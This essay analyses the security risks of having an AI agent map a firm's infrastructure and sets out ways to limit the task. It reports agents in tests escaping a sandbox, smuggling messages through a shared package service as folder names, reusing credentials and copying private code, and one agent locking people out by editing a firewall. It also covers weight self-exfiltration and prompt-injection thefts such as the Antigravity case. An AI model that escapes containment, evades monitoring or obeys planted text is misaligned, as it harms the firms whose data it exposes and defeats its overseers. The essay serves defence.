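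Nobody has published a case quite like this, but agents have done similar things in tests. OpenAI's agents posted notes on an outside wiki and copied private code from Hugging Face, and Irregular's agents moved data out of a fictional company while doing routine tasks. Such cases should be rarer when an agent has working tools and can report that it is stuck.

An agent can also open an outbound route without sending anything through it. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the OpenClaw agent a basic request to diagnose a security matter, with no attacker involved. The agent inspected the system, changed its firewall, restarted services and eventually made the machine inaccessible. Each step had a plausible reason. These changes shut people out, but an agent that edits firewall rules to fix a problem could just as easily let data out. This single demonstration used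 an ambiguous request, so it doesn't show how often agents make such changes.

In the most serious case, a model might copy its own weights to a machine outside its developer's control. Anthropic's February risk report lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among eight pathways by which a misaligned model could do severe damage. A map could help such a model find its weights and the least guarded way out. It would be less useful for getting a second employee's approval to read the weights, and the model would still need somewhere with enough specialised hardware to run. For most organisations, the diagram website is a more likely problem.

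### When an outsider steers the agent

In prompt injection, an agent mistakes someone else's text for an instruction. An attacker can use this to control an agent without breaking into the machine it runs on. The attacker puts instructions in a web page or file, and the agent reads them and carries them out with its own permissions.

This works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one sequence of text. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure to separate the two "instruction boundary collapse". They add that agents are more exposed than chatbots, because an agent carries what it has read from one step to the next and has tools to act on it. A sentence can lead an agent to open a file and send it somewhere, while a chatbot would at worst repeat the sentence.

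Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against giving an agent three things together: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. With all three, an attacker's text can tell the agent to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft, because the agent then has no private data to send, doesn't read the attacker's text, or has no way to send the data out.

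Two of Willison's ingredients correspond to the conditions for exfiltration, since an agent with access to private data can read it and usually find it. The third, untrusted text, can give the agent a reason to send the data. An agent that would not otherwise send data anywhere may do so if it believes that someone with authority has asked.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack. One case involved a tool that connects agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The tool could read private code and public comments, which anyone can write. It could also publish proposed changes, so it alone gave the attacker everything needed. An agent that maps infrastructure could do similar work, since many firms keep their infrastructure code on GitHub.

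Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a later case that is closer still. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny print on a web page that looked like a guide for programmers. Google's coding agent Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's files, and sent them out by opening a malicious website in its browser.

Companies promptly fixed nearly all the cases on Willison's 2025 list, usually by blocking the route the data had taken. These fixes show how useful it is to control outbound routes. But a company can block routes only in its own product, and a firm that connects an agent to tools from several suppliers may recreate the same combination.

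Filters that look for malicious instructions help less than their detection rates suggest. Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, because attackers can keep trying and often lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. If an attacker plants 20 differently worded texts and the filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. The chance of a theft is lower, because the agent might still ignore any text that gets through.

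### A mapping agent's exposure to prompt injection

The example firm's agent has a lot of private data, and the build server has an outbound route because it downloads software. Whether the agent also reads untrusted text depends on how it makes the map. Names and settings in the cloud provider's records come mostly from the firm's own staff, but outsiders can influence other sources. Web server logs record part of what visitors send, suppliers write the manuals that the agent consults about software versions, and a scanned machine's reply contains whatever text its operator chose. An attacker could plant instructions in any of these sources, or false entries to mislead later readers of the map.

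A simple inventory drawn from cloud records carries a fairly low risk of prompt injection. The risk rises when the agent reads logs, comments and code to work out who owns a system and what depends on it, which is the work that makes an agent more useful than a scanning program.

A commissioned map also makes the attacker's job easier. Someone who plants text on a web page usually knows little about the firm whose agent will read it. In the Antigravity case, the hidden instructions had to make the agent search for things worth taking. An agent that has just documented 200 systems has already done that search and put the results in one file, so an attacker could ask for the inventory without knowing any machine's name. The agent could send the 5-megabyte file in half a second through a channel the firm allows, such as a website where the attacker also has an account. Deng and colleagues warn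 about data leaving through channels that look legitimate.

Such attacks may be harder in practice than demonstrations suggest. The blogger's review of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a version of this argument that Anthropic made about biological weapons. If attackers could reliably hijack other people's agents, they would have a strong financial reason to do so at scale, because they could use expensive models for ordinary work for free. No large operation of that kind is known to have succeeded, so the practical barriers are probably high.

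This is decent evidence that nobody can take over agents cheaply and keep control of them, but weaker evidence about map theft. Hijacking agents for free computing is worthwhile only if it lasts and covers many agents, whereas a thief needs just one agent to follow one instruction once. Models have probably become better at ignoring planted instructions since the cases Willison collected in 2025, but an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate.

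Prompt injection seems the more pressing of the two causes for an ordinary firm. Researchers have shown it repeatedly in products people were using, whereas most evidence of agents taking data unprompted comes from tests with unusual conditions. An attacker also chooses what to take and where to send it, so a successful theft is likely to do more damage than an agent's clumsy use of a public website. It is less clear which cause is more pressing at an AI developer, because the agents are more capable, safeguards are sometimes turned off for testing, and the model weights are stored there.

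### Tests of the separate abilities

AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tests whether agents have the abilities they would need to copy themselves and survive outside their developer's control. It covers obtaining money and computing power, exfiltrating model weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families, and AISI tested five models.

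The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when AISI counted only the hardest version of each. The models could take weights from systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. AISI concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

A score here is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so an agent that succeeds 7% of the time on a single attempt would score about 50%. This is a sensible way to find out whether a model has an ability at all. But it overstates the danger where one failed attempt would raise an alarm, as it often would in a guarded environment.

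The scores are also old. In December 2025 AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Later tests cover some of the same abilities in more realistic networks. But to beat AISI's Zero Energy range, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, an agent has to gain administrative control, which it could do without sending any data out. Irregular's evasion tests are better evidence of whether an agent could move data unnoticed, though they don't involve a terabyte of weights and a bandwidth limit.

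Like the hacking tests, these don't compare agents with and without a commissioned map, so they don't measure how much risk the map adds. An overall score can't replace that comparison, because two agents can both score zero for different reasons. An agent that never finds the weights would gain a lot from a map, while one that finds them but can't get approval to read them would gain almost nothing.

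## What the written map reveals and who reads it later

After the example firm's agent finishes its inventory, the firm can shut the agent down and withdraw its credentials. But the map remains in a wiki, code repository or shared folder, where employees, other agents and perhaps intruders may read it for years. Even an agent that stayed within its scope can therefore leave behind a file that contains a working password or helps an intruder find the payroll data.

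### Facts that become sensitive together

Facts that are harmless individually can be sensitive when combined. Under section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's standards for secrecy and that the individual items don't reveal. Those standards require that the government own or control the information and that an official be able to identify or describe the damage its disclosure could do to national security. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, including one that covers the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. A map of a military network could therefore be classified even if every entry in it is unclassified.

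The order is still in force. In an August 2026 post, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees US classification, describes the order as the source of the current rules. The compilation rule is older than the order, and the Federation of American Scientists quotes the same wording from the previous order. It also reports that the US Navy told its classifiers to consider compilation because of the volume of data on its networks.

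The order doesn't bind the example firm, but the firm can use its test. The last column is for recording whether the entries together reveal anything that no single entry does.

| Entries in the firm's inventory | What they reveal | Does it take a combination? |
|---|---|---|
| A public web server runs outdated software. | A possible way in | No |
| The deployment account can read the payroll backups. | An unintended route to salary data | No |
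| An engineer's account logs in to the build server. The same account administers the backup server, which holds the passwords of 60 databases. | A route from the build server to 60 databases | Yes |
| Ten servers have no owner, and hardly any traffic reaches them. | Which servers are probably decoys | Yes |

The first two entries are sensitive by themselves. The route to the 60 databases appears only when someone puts the entries together, so a reviewer who reads them one by one could easily miss it. Among 200 systems, there are 39,800 possible connections from one system to another, and an inventory ten times as long would have about 100 times as many.

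How much the rule achieves depends on how hard the items are to collect. If they are all open, an adversary can make the same compilation, so classifying it seems to achieve little. Anyone can scan the firm's public web servers, but the facts about the engineer's account are in the internal records of separate teams, and an outsider would have to get into each. Someone who already has read access to all of those records can now use an agent to do in hours what might have taken a person weeks, so the firm can no longer count on the tedium of the job to deter them.

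In a March notice, ISOO (2026) prohibits government staff from entering classified or controlled information into AI systems that connect to the internet or to infrastructure outside their agency's control. This rule covers what people enter, but a mapping agent could read only unclassified records and still produce a map that should be classified, on a system that nobody has approved for classified information.

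### The theft from the Army National Guard

A 2024 theft from a US state's Army National Guard shows that intruders do collect such documents. The Department of Homeland Security described it in a June 2025 memo, which a transparency group obtained through a public records request. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hacks into National Guard systems a ‘serious escalation,’ experts warn* (2025) reports that the hacking group Salt Typhoon "extensively compromised" the state's network between March and December 2024. US officials and security companies link Salt Typhoon and several other groups to the Chinese government. The NSA, a US intelligence agency, has connected activity that partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon's to companies that serve China's military and Ministry of State Security.

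The intruders took the network's configuration and its data traffic with Guard networks in every other state and at least four territories. The stolen data included administrator credentials and network diagrams, which the department warned could help the group hack those other units. The intruders also took a map of locations around the state and personal information about service members. In about 14 states, Guard units work with centres that share information about cyber and other threats, so an attack on one unit could also affect organisations outside the Guard.

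The memo also says that Salt Typhoon stole configuration files from other US government bodies and critical infrastructure between January and March 2024. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quotes the department as writing that at least one of these files "later informed their compromise of a vulnerable device" at another US agency. The Daily Beast reports a Defense Department count of 1,462 configuration files stolen from about 70 government and infrastructure bodies between January 2023 and March 2024.

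The evidence that the files were useful comes mostly from that one device, and "informed" could mean anything from supplying an address to revealing the weakness. The memo describes only what the group could do with the diagrams. The group also stole administrator credentials along with them, and those would have been valuable without any diagram. The theft does not prove that the intruders valued the diagrams highly, because copying a few small files takes almost no effort.

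A map can expose people who had no say in making it. The Guard's records described its connections to networks in other states. A commissioned inventory of the example firm would probably list the firm's links to its suppliers, customers and payroll processor, and a thief could use that list to plan an attack on any of them.

### Passwords in state files

Administrators know that a list of credentials is sensitive, but infrastructure code can create one without anybody asking for it. Terraform, for example, keeps a state file with the settings of each resource it has built, and those settings may include a database's initial password.

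*Manage sensitive data in your configuration*, by HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, explains that if an engineer writes a secret into a definition file, Terraform copies it into the state file and the plan file, which holds a preview of the next changes. When engineers run Terraform on their own computers, it saves the state file as plain text, so anyone who opens the file can read the secret.

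When engineers label a value "sensitive", Terraform hides it on the screen but still writes it to both files. HashiCorp's *Handling sensitive values in state* confirms that the label doesn't encrypt or obscure the stored value. Teams can keep the state file on a remote service that encrypts it, which protects the values if someone steals the disk. An agent with permission to read the state can still see them, because the service decrypts the file for any authorised reader.

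Terraform always saved such values before version 1.11, according to HashiCorp's *Ephemeral values in Terraform*. Version 1.10 introduced ephemeral values, which exist only while Terraform is running. Version 1.11 added settings that Terraform can write but doesn't store, so it can give a new database its password and then discard the password. Fee (2026), in *Secrets in Terraform State*, dates the two releases to November 2024 and February 2025. OpenTofu, a tool that developers split off from Terraform, takes another approach and can encrypt the whole state file.

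After upgrading, engineers still have to rewrite their definitions to use the new features, which work only where the plug-in for a cloud service supports them. HashiCorp still advises customers to treat state as sensitive. Some of the engineers who wrote the example firm's definitions have left, so many of the old definitions have probably not been rewritten.

The firm's agent reads the state file because it has to compare the definitions with what actually exists. Any password in the file then becomes part of the model's input and can end up in the agent's saved memory, its activity log and the finished inventory. Letting the agent preview changes without applying them is still safer for the infrastructure, but a saved preview is a plan file and may hold another copy of the passwords.

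### Agents that start from earlier notes

Other agents will probably read the inventory too. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes operations agents that consult runbooks (written procedures for handling faults) and histories of past incidents. An inventory is an obvious addition because it saves each new agent from rediscovering 200 systems before starting work.

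Notes can give readers information that access controls would otherwise keep from them. Suppose the example firm sets up a second agent to find out why its website is slow, and lets it read the settings of the web servers but of no other systems. If this agent can also open the inventory, it can learn about the payroll backups, the decoys and where the firm keeps its logs, without the broad permissions the mapping agent needed to collect those facts.

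That knowledge doesn't let the second agent open the payroll backups, but a password left in the map might. In July, OpenAI's agents reused credentials that earlier agents had posted for them. The earlier agents shared those credentials deliberately, but a mapping agent might copy a password into its notes just because it appeared in a system's settings. A later agent could then use the password without realising that it was exceeding its scope, because a password in the firm's official inventory looks like something the firm has provided for the job.

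Shutting down the mapping agent does not solve these problems. Deleting the inventory may not help either, if other agents have already copied parts of it into their own notes. Changing the password does work, but only if someone knows it was in the notes.

To avoid exposing secrets, a map could give the place where the firm keeps a password and leave out the password itself. Authorised readers could still fetch it, and everyone else would learn only that it exists. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar approach for the records of long agent runs, which would hold identifiers, labels and pointers to the full contents because storing everything is expensive.

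### Old entries and misreadings

A map starts going out of date as soon as the agent finishes it. Suppose 2% of the entries that are still correct become wrong each month because somebody moves, replaces or reconfigures a system. Of the firm's 200 entries, about 157 would still be correct after a year and about 97 after three years.

For an engineer, 43 wrong entries after one year are a serious problem, since any of them could be the machine that needs an urgent patch. An old map can stay useful to an intruder long after the firm's engineers have stopped trusting it. Even after three years, with about half the entries wrong, it would still save the intruder much of the search for a working login. The 2% figure is invented, and entries don't all go out of date at the same speed. A firm may change its passwords every few months and keep its main database in the same place for a decade.

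Other entries are wrong from the beginning. An agent might guess from an old tag that an undocumented database belongs to the billing team. It may then record that guess in the same way as the software version next to it, which it read directly from the machine. If a second agent repeats the guess in its own notes, an engineer who compares the two documents will find that they agree, even though both are based on the same tag.

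Readers could catch more of these mistakes if they knew where each entry came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system that diagnosed faults in four logged stages, which let its developers find which stage had gone wrong and rerun the work from there with a correction. A mapping agent could keep a similar record of what it measured and what it inferred. This record would help less if someone had tampered with the measurements.

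### Text that outsiders plant

Agents that run computer systems rely on telemetry, the logs, measurements and traces that show what a system is doing. Some of it comes from the system's users, including strangers. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether a stranger could use telemetry to mislead an agent. "AIOps" is the industry's term for using AI in IT operations.

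The researchers set up three practice applications, none of which had a fault: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They played an outsider with no special access and no knowledge of the systems, and planted text that paired a false explanation for an apparent fault with a harmful repair. The repairs were to install software from an untrusted source, return to a version with known weaknesses, or loosen a security setting. The researchers tested two agent designs, each on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and ran every combination five times, for a total of 180 trials.

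The agent chose the repair the attacker wanted in 90% of the trials, on average. Another AI model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. The attack worked least often on the hotel service, at 82%, largely because the little text outsiders could plant there reached the agent garbled.

The researchers also tried ordinary prompt injection, planting direct instructions in the set-up where their own attack had worked best, and every attempt failed. The agents identified the text as malicious in just over half of the attempts and ignored it in most of the others. They were evidently much better at rejecting instructions in their data than at rejecting false explanations. Three existing tools for detecting prompt injection also consistently missed the false explanations.

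The agents also made the false explanations more convincing. In one trial, an agent blamed the fault on the web server and added the exact version running, which the attacker hadn't supplied. Pasquini and colleagues warn that true details like this make a human reviewer more likely to accept a false diagnosis. The danger seems at least as great in an inventory, where a false entry would appear among hundreds of accurate ones.

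These figures are too old to show how often current agents would be fooled. The newer of the two models was more resistant, but even with the more elaborate agent design it accepted the harmful repair in 82% of trials. The trials also measured only the repairs that agents proposed, which a person would have to approve in many companies.

A mapping agent doesn't normally repair anything, so a false explanation would do less immediate damage, but it could do more later because the agent writes it down. Suppose an attacker labels a machine they control as a retired test server, and the agent copies that description into the inventory. Engineers may then leave the machine alone for months. Another agent with permission to change systems may act on the entry with no sign that the claim came from outside. Help Net Security lists corrupted runbooks and incident histories among the known ways to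 bias an agent's diagnoses. It also describes attackers flooding an agent's reference material with documents that make it refuse to work, which could stall incident response.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence. Before the agent reads a record, a filter removes any values that an outsider could have supplied. It blocked the attacks with almost no effect on the agents' normal work, because text from outsiders rarely helps much in diagnosing a fault. The filter covers only the records that its set-up stage identifies as open to outsiders, and the researchers advise people to check its rules by hand.

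An inventory is harder to protect in this way. An attacker may also have written the name and software version that a machine reports, and a mapping agent can't discard them because the firm asked it to record them. It could compare them with the cloud provider's records, which are harder for an outsider to alter. This wouldn't work for machines missing from those records, and finding such machines is one of the main reasons to make an inventory.

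### Whether the firm would be safer without a map

The firm needs a written map to patch its servers and correct its permissions, even if not writing one might seem safer. Without it, a determined intruder could come to know the network better than the firm does. The theft from the National Guard doesn't weaken the case for keeping a map, because the Guard could hardly have run its network without diagrams.

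The argument shows that the firm needs the information, but not that it needs to keep all of it indefinitely in one file open to everyone. For example, the route from the build server to the 60 databases depends on three facts. Suppose three teams each keep one of them, and an intruder has a 20% chance of obtaining any one team's records, independently of the others. The intruder then has a 0.8% chance of obtaining all three. If the firm puts all three in a single map and protects it no better than one team's records, the chance is 20%.

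If the firm splits the map, it should expect more small leaks but fewer complete ones, since the chance that at least one of the three sets of records leaks is 49%. That is worthwhile for facts that are dangerous only in combination, but splitting does little for an entry that is dangerous by itself, such as a password. The calculation also fails if one stolen administrator account opens all three sets, or if one agent can read them all and reassemble the map. Splitting can also hinder engineers, who may need to see all of a service's connections at once when it fails.

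Too much secrecy would also cause problems. Lauren Harper argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) that leaving classification to officials' discretion has produced far too many secrets. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 49 million decisions to classify material derived from existing secrets. A firm that restricted access to its whole inventory would have the same problem on a smaller scale, and its engineers would probably start keeping private lists that were less accurate than the inventory and harder to protect.

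Two ideas in the Obama administration's order would suit the firm better. If only a small part of a document is secret, officials should put that part in a separate addendum where practical, so that the rest can circulate. They must also decide at the start when the secrecy will end. The firm could let its engineers see the names, owners and versions they need for patching, and give the description of routes between accounts only to the few people who correct permissions.

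The firm needs to decide how long to keep the sensitive part of the map. The list of owners and versions has to last as long as the systems do, but the firm needs a description of an open route to the payroll backups only until someone closes the route and checks that it has stayed closed.

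## How to limit a mapping task

The example firm can avoid collecting many sensitive facts. It asked its agent to document all 200 systems and ran it on the build server under an account that can change those systems. A narrower task could give the engineers most of what they need with much less access. Nobody has published a test of a complete mapping task limited in this way, so the evidence for the steps below comes from incidents, security-testing practice and experiments on other kinds of agent work.

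In May 2026 CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US released joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Under it, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access, and the firm's original task meets neither condition.

### State the question the map must answer

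The instruction "Document the account" gives an agent a reason to record almost anything. Suppose a firm mainly needs to know which systems run outdated software and who can patch them. The agent then only has to record each system's name, owner and software version, and whether the internet can reach it. For 200 systems, that makes 800 facts, none of which describes who can log in where or which account can read the backups. If the firm later wants to know who can read the payroll data, it can set a separate task about that one database and show the answer to fewer people.

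An agent with a narrow question is also less likely to get stuck, as long as the firm tells it that "no access" is an acceptable answer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend tightly defined objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules, and settings that make an agent stop and ask a person when it is unsure.

NIST's inventory control allows a mapping task to be limited to a narrow question. The inventory must include every component, but each organisation decides what to record about them.

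If the firm asked only for a patching inventory, it wouldn't learn about the four systems that wrongly accept the build server's identity, because nobody asked about permissions. The wording of the question also doesn't limit what the agent can do. An agent running under the deployment account can still read the payroll backups, so the firm has to narrow the agent's access as well.

### Use exported records before live probing

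An engineer can export the cloud provider's resource lists, the firewall rules and the infrastructure code, and give them to the agent as files. The agent then needs no cloud identity or connection to the systems, and without them it can't try a login or disturb a fragile machine. Before handing over the files, the engineer can also remove text that outsiders might have written.

Security testers already order their work by risk. Scarfone and colleagues rate reviewing documents and settings as minimal risk, finding and identifying machines as moderate, and confirming weaknesses by attacking them as high. Their example of an assessment designed to keep its own risk low starts with documents, moves on to firewall rules and settings, and ends with scanning.

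Records omit machines that nobody registered, but passive discovery can find some of them by listening to network traffic and noting which machines communicate, without sending anything. It misses machines that stay silent while it listens. It is also slower than active scanning, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that an active scan can slow a network, set off alarms and crash older systems. The firm could run an ordinary scanner over the parts of the network where the records look doubtful and add the results to the folder. The agent could then compare the results with the records without accessing the network.

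Exporting takes work, and a firm with three days to patch a flaw can't rely on last month's files. A script that repeats the export every night would solve most of that problem.

### Run the agent outside the system it maps

On the build server, the agent had the deployment account's permissions, could connect to the other systems and could see some of how it was supervised. The firm could instead run it outside the infrastructure it is mapping, on a virtual machine in a separate cloud account, with only its tools and the exported files.

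A single barrier around that machine may not be enough. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, one of the agents in its hacking tests gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. A second agent did the same that night and tried to reach the internet. Network controls blocked it, but it then got out through the shared package service. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with independent network limits on the sandbox and the cluster. An agent that breaks out of the sandbox should still face limits it can't change from there.

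The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend giving every agent its own identity and preventing it from writing to logs. If the firm's agent shares the deployment account with the installation software, the logs show the same name whichever of them opened a database.

A separate account takes some work to set up but adds little other expense. It offers much less protection if the agent turns out to need live access to the systems it maps, because the firm must then give the agent an identity that those systems accept. The identity's read permissions then matter more than where the agent runs.

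### Grant access to descriptions and not contents

Read-only access prevents changes, but it may let an agent open every file in the account. An inventory needs to record that a payroll database exists, which version it runs and who owns it, but not the salaries it contains.

The large cloud providers all separate descriptions from contents to some extent, but their names for the roles are confusing:

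| Provider | Mostly describes resources | Can also open contents |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | ViewOnlyAccess | ReadOnlyAccess, which includes files in storage |
| Microsoft Azure | Reader | Reader with an added data role, such as Storage Blob Data Reader |
| Google Cloud | Cloud Asset Viewer | Viewer, which includes data in some services |

Azure's Reader role is closer to AWS's view-only policy, while Google's Viewer role is closer to AWS's read-only policy. Providers also revise these roles, so the firm should check whether the agent can read stored files by putting a harmless file in storage and trying to open it with the agent's identity.

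A firm can narrow access further by working out permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces this ideal to Saltzer and Schroeder, who set out principles of computer security in 1975. Companies gave permissions to broad job roles instead, because nobody could reset an employee's access for every piece of work. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can calculate the permissions when somebody assigns the task. The paper argues that an agent, however capable, can't misuse a credential that the system never issues.

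Withholding a credential works only if the agent can't find another that gives the same access. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face with credentials that nobody had issued to them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend credentials that expire when the job is done. If the agent maps for an hour each week, a permanent credential is open to theft and misuse for all 168 hours of the week, while one that expires after the job is usable for only one.

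Descriptions can still contain secrets, for instance if an engineer put a password in a program's start-up settings. Terraform's state file can contain them too, so the agent should receive a copy with the values removed. Restricting the agent also hides some useful clues. If it can't look inside an unlabelled database, it is less likely to work out which team owns the database and may have to leave the owner blank.

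### Exclude credential stores and the agent's own host

A credential store is a service that keeps passwords and keys for other programs. The inventory should record that the store exists and who looks after it, but the agent shouldn't list what is inside. A reader who saw only the names of the passwords could still learn which systems have one and where to find it. An agent whose role only lets it describe resources may still be able to see those names, so the firm has to block its access to the store separately.

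The map should also leave out the agent's own host, its activity logs and the tools that monitor it. The people who supervise the agent can document these. Leaving them out is easy if the agent runs in a separate account, because its host then isn't among the 200 systems.

Scarfone and colleagues advise listing excluded systems by network address and preferably also by name, and they give a payroll database as an example. Human testers need this list because they often have the technical means to reach everything on it. Giving it to an agent is less sensible, because it would also show the agent which systems are most valuable. The firm could instead enforce the exclusions through permissions and firewall rules, leave the list with its security team, and tell the agent only which systems it may examine.

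A list of permitted systems is also safer when the firm has forgotten a system, because anything not on the list is out of bounds by default. This is a drawback for an inventory, which is supposed to find forgotten systems. The ordinary scanner can look for them instead, and an engineer can decide whether to add them to the agent's list.

### Close outbound routes, including shared services

Slowing the agent's outbound traffic won't protect a file as small as an inventory, so the firm has to remove the routes.

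Blocking the known route may not be enough. When OpenAI repaired its package service in July, it withdrew the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests that agents could make. Agents still got out about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and they wrote their new messages as folder names. Any service that one agent can write to and another can read can carry messages, even if nobody designed it for that.

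OpenAI later removed the package service from its research containers. In the new design OpenAI describes, research systems may contact only approved destinations, with limits on indirect paths through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. High-risk workloads can't reach the internet directly or through another system, except for a service that supplies cached web content for specific jobs. Separate gateways and firewalls enforce the limits, and other controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network boundaries. OpenAI says less about how well these changes have worked than about the changes themselves.

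The example firm can restrict network access further, because an agent that works from exported files hardly needs a network. The firm can install the agent's tools in advance, including a drawing program that works, and supply a copy of the public lists of known software flaws. It should also remove less obvious routes out, such as shared folders and chat tools. A person can collect the finished file. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval before an agent sends data out of a network, and in this design the finished file would be the only data to send.

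The connection to the model's provider is hard to close, because the harness sends everything the agent reads over it unless the firm runs a model on its own hardware. The firm can put the harness on a different machine from the one where the agent's commands run, so that those commands can't use the connection. The provider still receives most of the map, and the firm has to be comfortable with that. Some open-weight models are good enough for this work, but running one takes expensive hardware and somebody to maintain it.

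### Let the agent propose changes but not apply them

An outage at AWS in December 2025 illustrates the difference between reading infrastructure and changing it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarises a *Financial Times* report, based on unnamed sources, that a service was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, resolve an issue without their intervention. According to the same report, as described in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Kiro decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working on.

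Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It also denied the newspaper's report of a second outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

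The two accounts disagree mostly about blame. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did, and although Kiro requests authorisation by default, engineers could still have chosen to let it work alone. If the newspaper's account is right, the agent made a bad decision and its permissions allowed it to act on that decision. With read-only access, Kiro could have reached the same conclusion and put it in a report, and an engineer could have rejected it. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems.

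The example firm should therefore let its agent write corrected infrastructure code, but have an engineer apply it from a separate account. The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own permissions, a rule the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state explicitly. They add that people, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

Code can also widen permissions indirectly by creating a machine with a more powerful identity attached. Whoever controls the machine can then use that identity. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that AWS restricts which roles someone may pass to a new machine, and that Google Cloud requires permission to act as the attached account. These protections matter most if the firm ever lets the agent apply its code. Google Cloud's *Persistence* describes a related alert, which appears when an AI agent grants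 someone a sensitive role. The alert is a useful backup, but it appears only after the agent has granted the role.

Approval has to apply to the exact code that will run. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. An early version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run something else. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the file's exact contents and making each approval valid for only one use.

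If the agent proposes 60 corrections and each takes ten minutes to check, an engineer will need ten hours to review them all, and tired reviewers miss mistakes.

### Declare targets and times, with a stop rule

If the agent does need live access, the firm should tell its security team what to expect. Rules of engagement for human testers are a good model. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that the rules list the testers' working hours, network addresses and targets, and state forbidden activities unambiguously. If some of the systems are on another company's network, that company usually has to agree in writing.

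Declaring scans helps because overreach is rare and scanning looks suspicious. Take 100,000 sessions of agent work, and suppose that 1 in 1,000 goes out of bounds. That makes 100 bad sessions, and a monitoring tool that flags 90% of them catches 90. What matters then is how many of the 99,900 ordinary sessions it flags too:

| Ordinary sessions flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
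|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | About 2% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | About 47% |

At 20 minutes a flag, staff would need about 1,700 hours to check every flag in the top row and 63 hours for the bottom row. People who find that 98% of flags are false will start to ignore them. OpenAI's staff could see the port sweep of 27 June and let the run continue.

The figures are invented, and the improvement depends on undeclared scans causing nearly all the false flags. If they cause only half, declaring them cuts the false-flag rate from 5% to 2.5%, and correct flags still make up less than 4% of the total.

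The NIST guide allows administrators to set monitoring tools to ignore activity from the testers' addresses. That is reasonable for trusted people but risky for an agent, because the tool would ignore the agent's improper actions too. If the share of bad sessions caught fell from 90% to 60%, the firm would miss 40 of every 100 bad sessions instead of 10. The firm would do better to ignore only scans that match the address, targets and hours it declared, and to flag anything else from the agent's machine. An agent that contacts an undeclared system would then break a simple rule, which is easier to detect than an unusual pattern.

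The firm also needs a rule for when the agent must stop. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers stop when an incident occurs and resume only with approval, though in many cases only work on the affected systems has to stop. The firm could require its agent to stop if the agent uses any identity but its own, contacts an undeclared system or tries to send data out. The Australian Signals Directorate (July 2026) also advised organisations to have ways to interrupt or halt an agent.

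OpenAI has adopted a stricter rule than its staff followed in June. It aims to have its monitoring system notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. If everyone meets these targets, staff should pause the work within about an hour, whereas on 19 July they took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs.

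Under this rule, staff need a reason to let the agent continue rather than a reason to stop it. This works only if false flags are fairly rare. With the figures in the table's top row, staff could face around 55 false flags for each correct one, and any they couldn't clear in time would interrupt legitimate work. With the bottom row's figures, they would face about one. The rule also protects better against a long attack than against the loss of the map.

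### Strip secrets from the result and restrict its readers

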